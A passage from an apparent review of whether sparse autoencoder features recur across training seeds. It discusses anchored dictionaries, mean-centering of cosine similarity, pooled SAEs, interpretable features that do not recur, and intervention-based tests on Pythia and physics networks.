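Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this result to the decoders' starting weights. The original experiments computed the representative points with a clustering algorithm that returned the same answer every time, so all the runs started with identical decoders. When Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia-160m with random starting weights, the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in another run was about 0.35 with the constraint and 0.17 without it.

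They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted. Subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity among the representative points for Pythia-160m from 0.36 to almost zero. Gerasimov and colleagues tried anchored dictionaries on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction results.

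Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On a standard set of tests, it was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 compared with 0.656) and slightly worse at changing one class without affecting others (0.090 compared with 0.107).

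Choosing features because they recur naturally produces a dictionary of recurring features, so the informative result is that reconstruction hardly suffers. During the further training, though, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that pooling avoids the trade-off between recurrence and reconstruction only by using several runs, and that no single training objective has yet been shown to avoid it.

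### Is consistency the right goal?

The anchored dictionaries show that consistency can be misleading, because identical starting weights can produce similar features even when the data does not determine them. Features that recur from independent starting weights may still reflect something else the runs share, such as the sparsity rule. A dictionary can also become more consistent by losing features, as when a weight penalty removes most of them.

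Features that don't recur can still be informative. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, yet a language model given a description of the feature could predict with 86.5% accuracy whether it was active. The experiment with the random GPT-2 means that such a score can't show that the model being studied uses the feature. An intervention, such as removing the feature and observing that model's output, is a better test.

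*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) used interventions of this kind on small networks trained to solve physics equations. Decoder directions from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Removing features nevertheless had similarly localised effects across separately trained networks. These results suggest that an analysis can give a repeatable answer even when its individual features do not recur. They don't show that the same feature has the same effect in every run, because the first result compares SAEs and the second compares networks.

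In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting stability across seeds and treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true features. How much stability matters depends on how the features are used. Someone who wants a feature that detects legal citations can test it on new documents, whether or not another run would find it. But one SAE isn't enough for a complete list of a model's concepts, however well it reconstructs the activations, because each run finds interpretable features that others miss.
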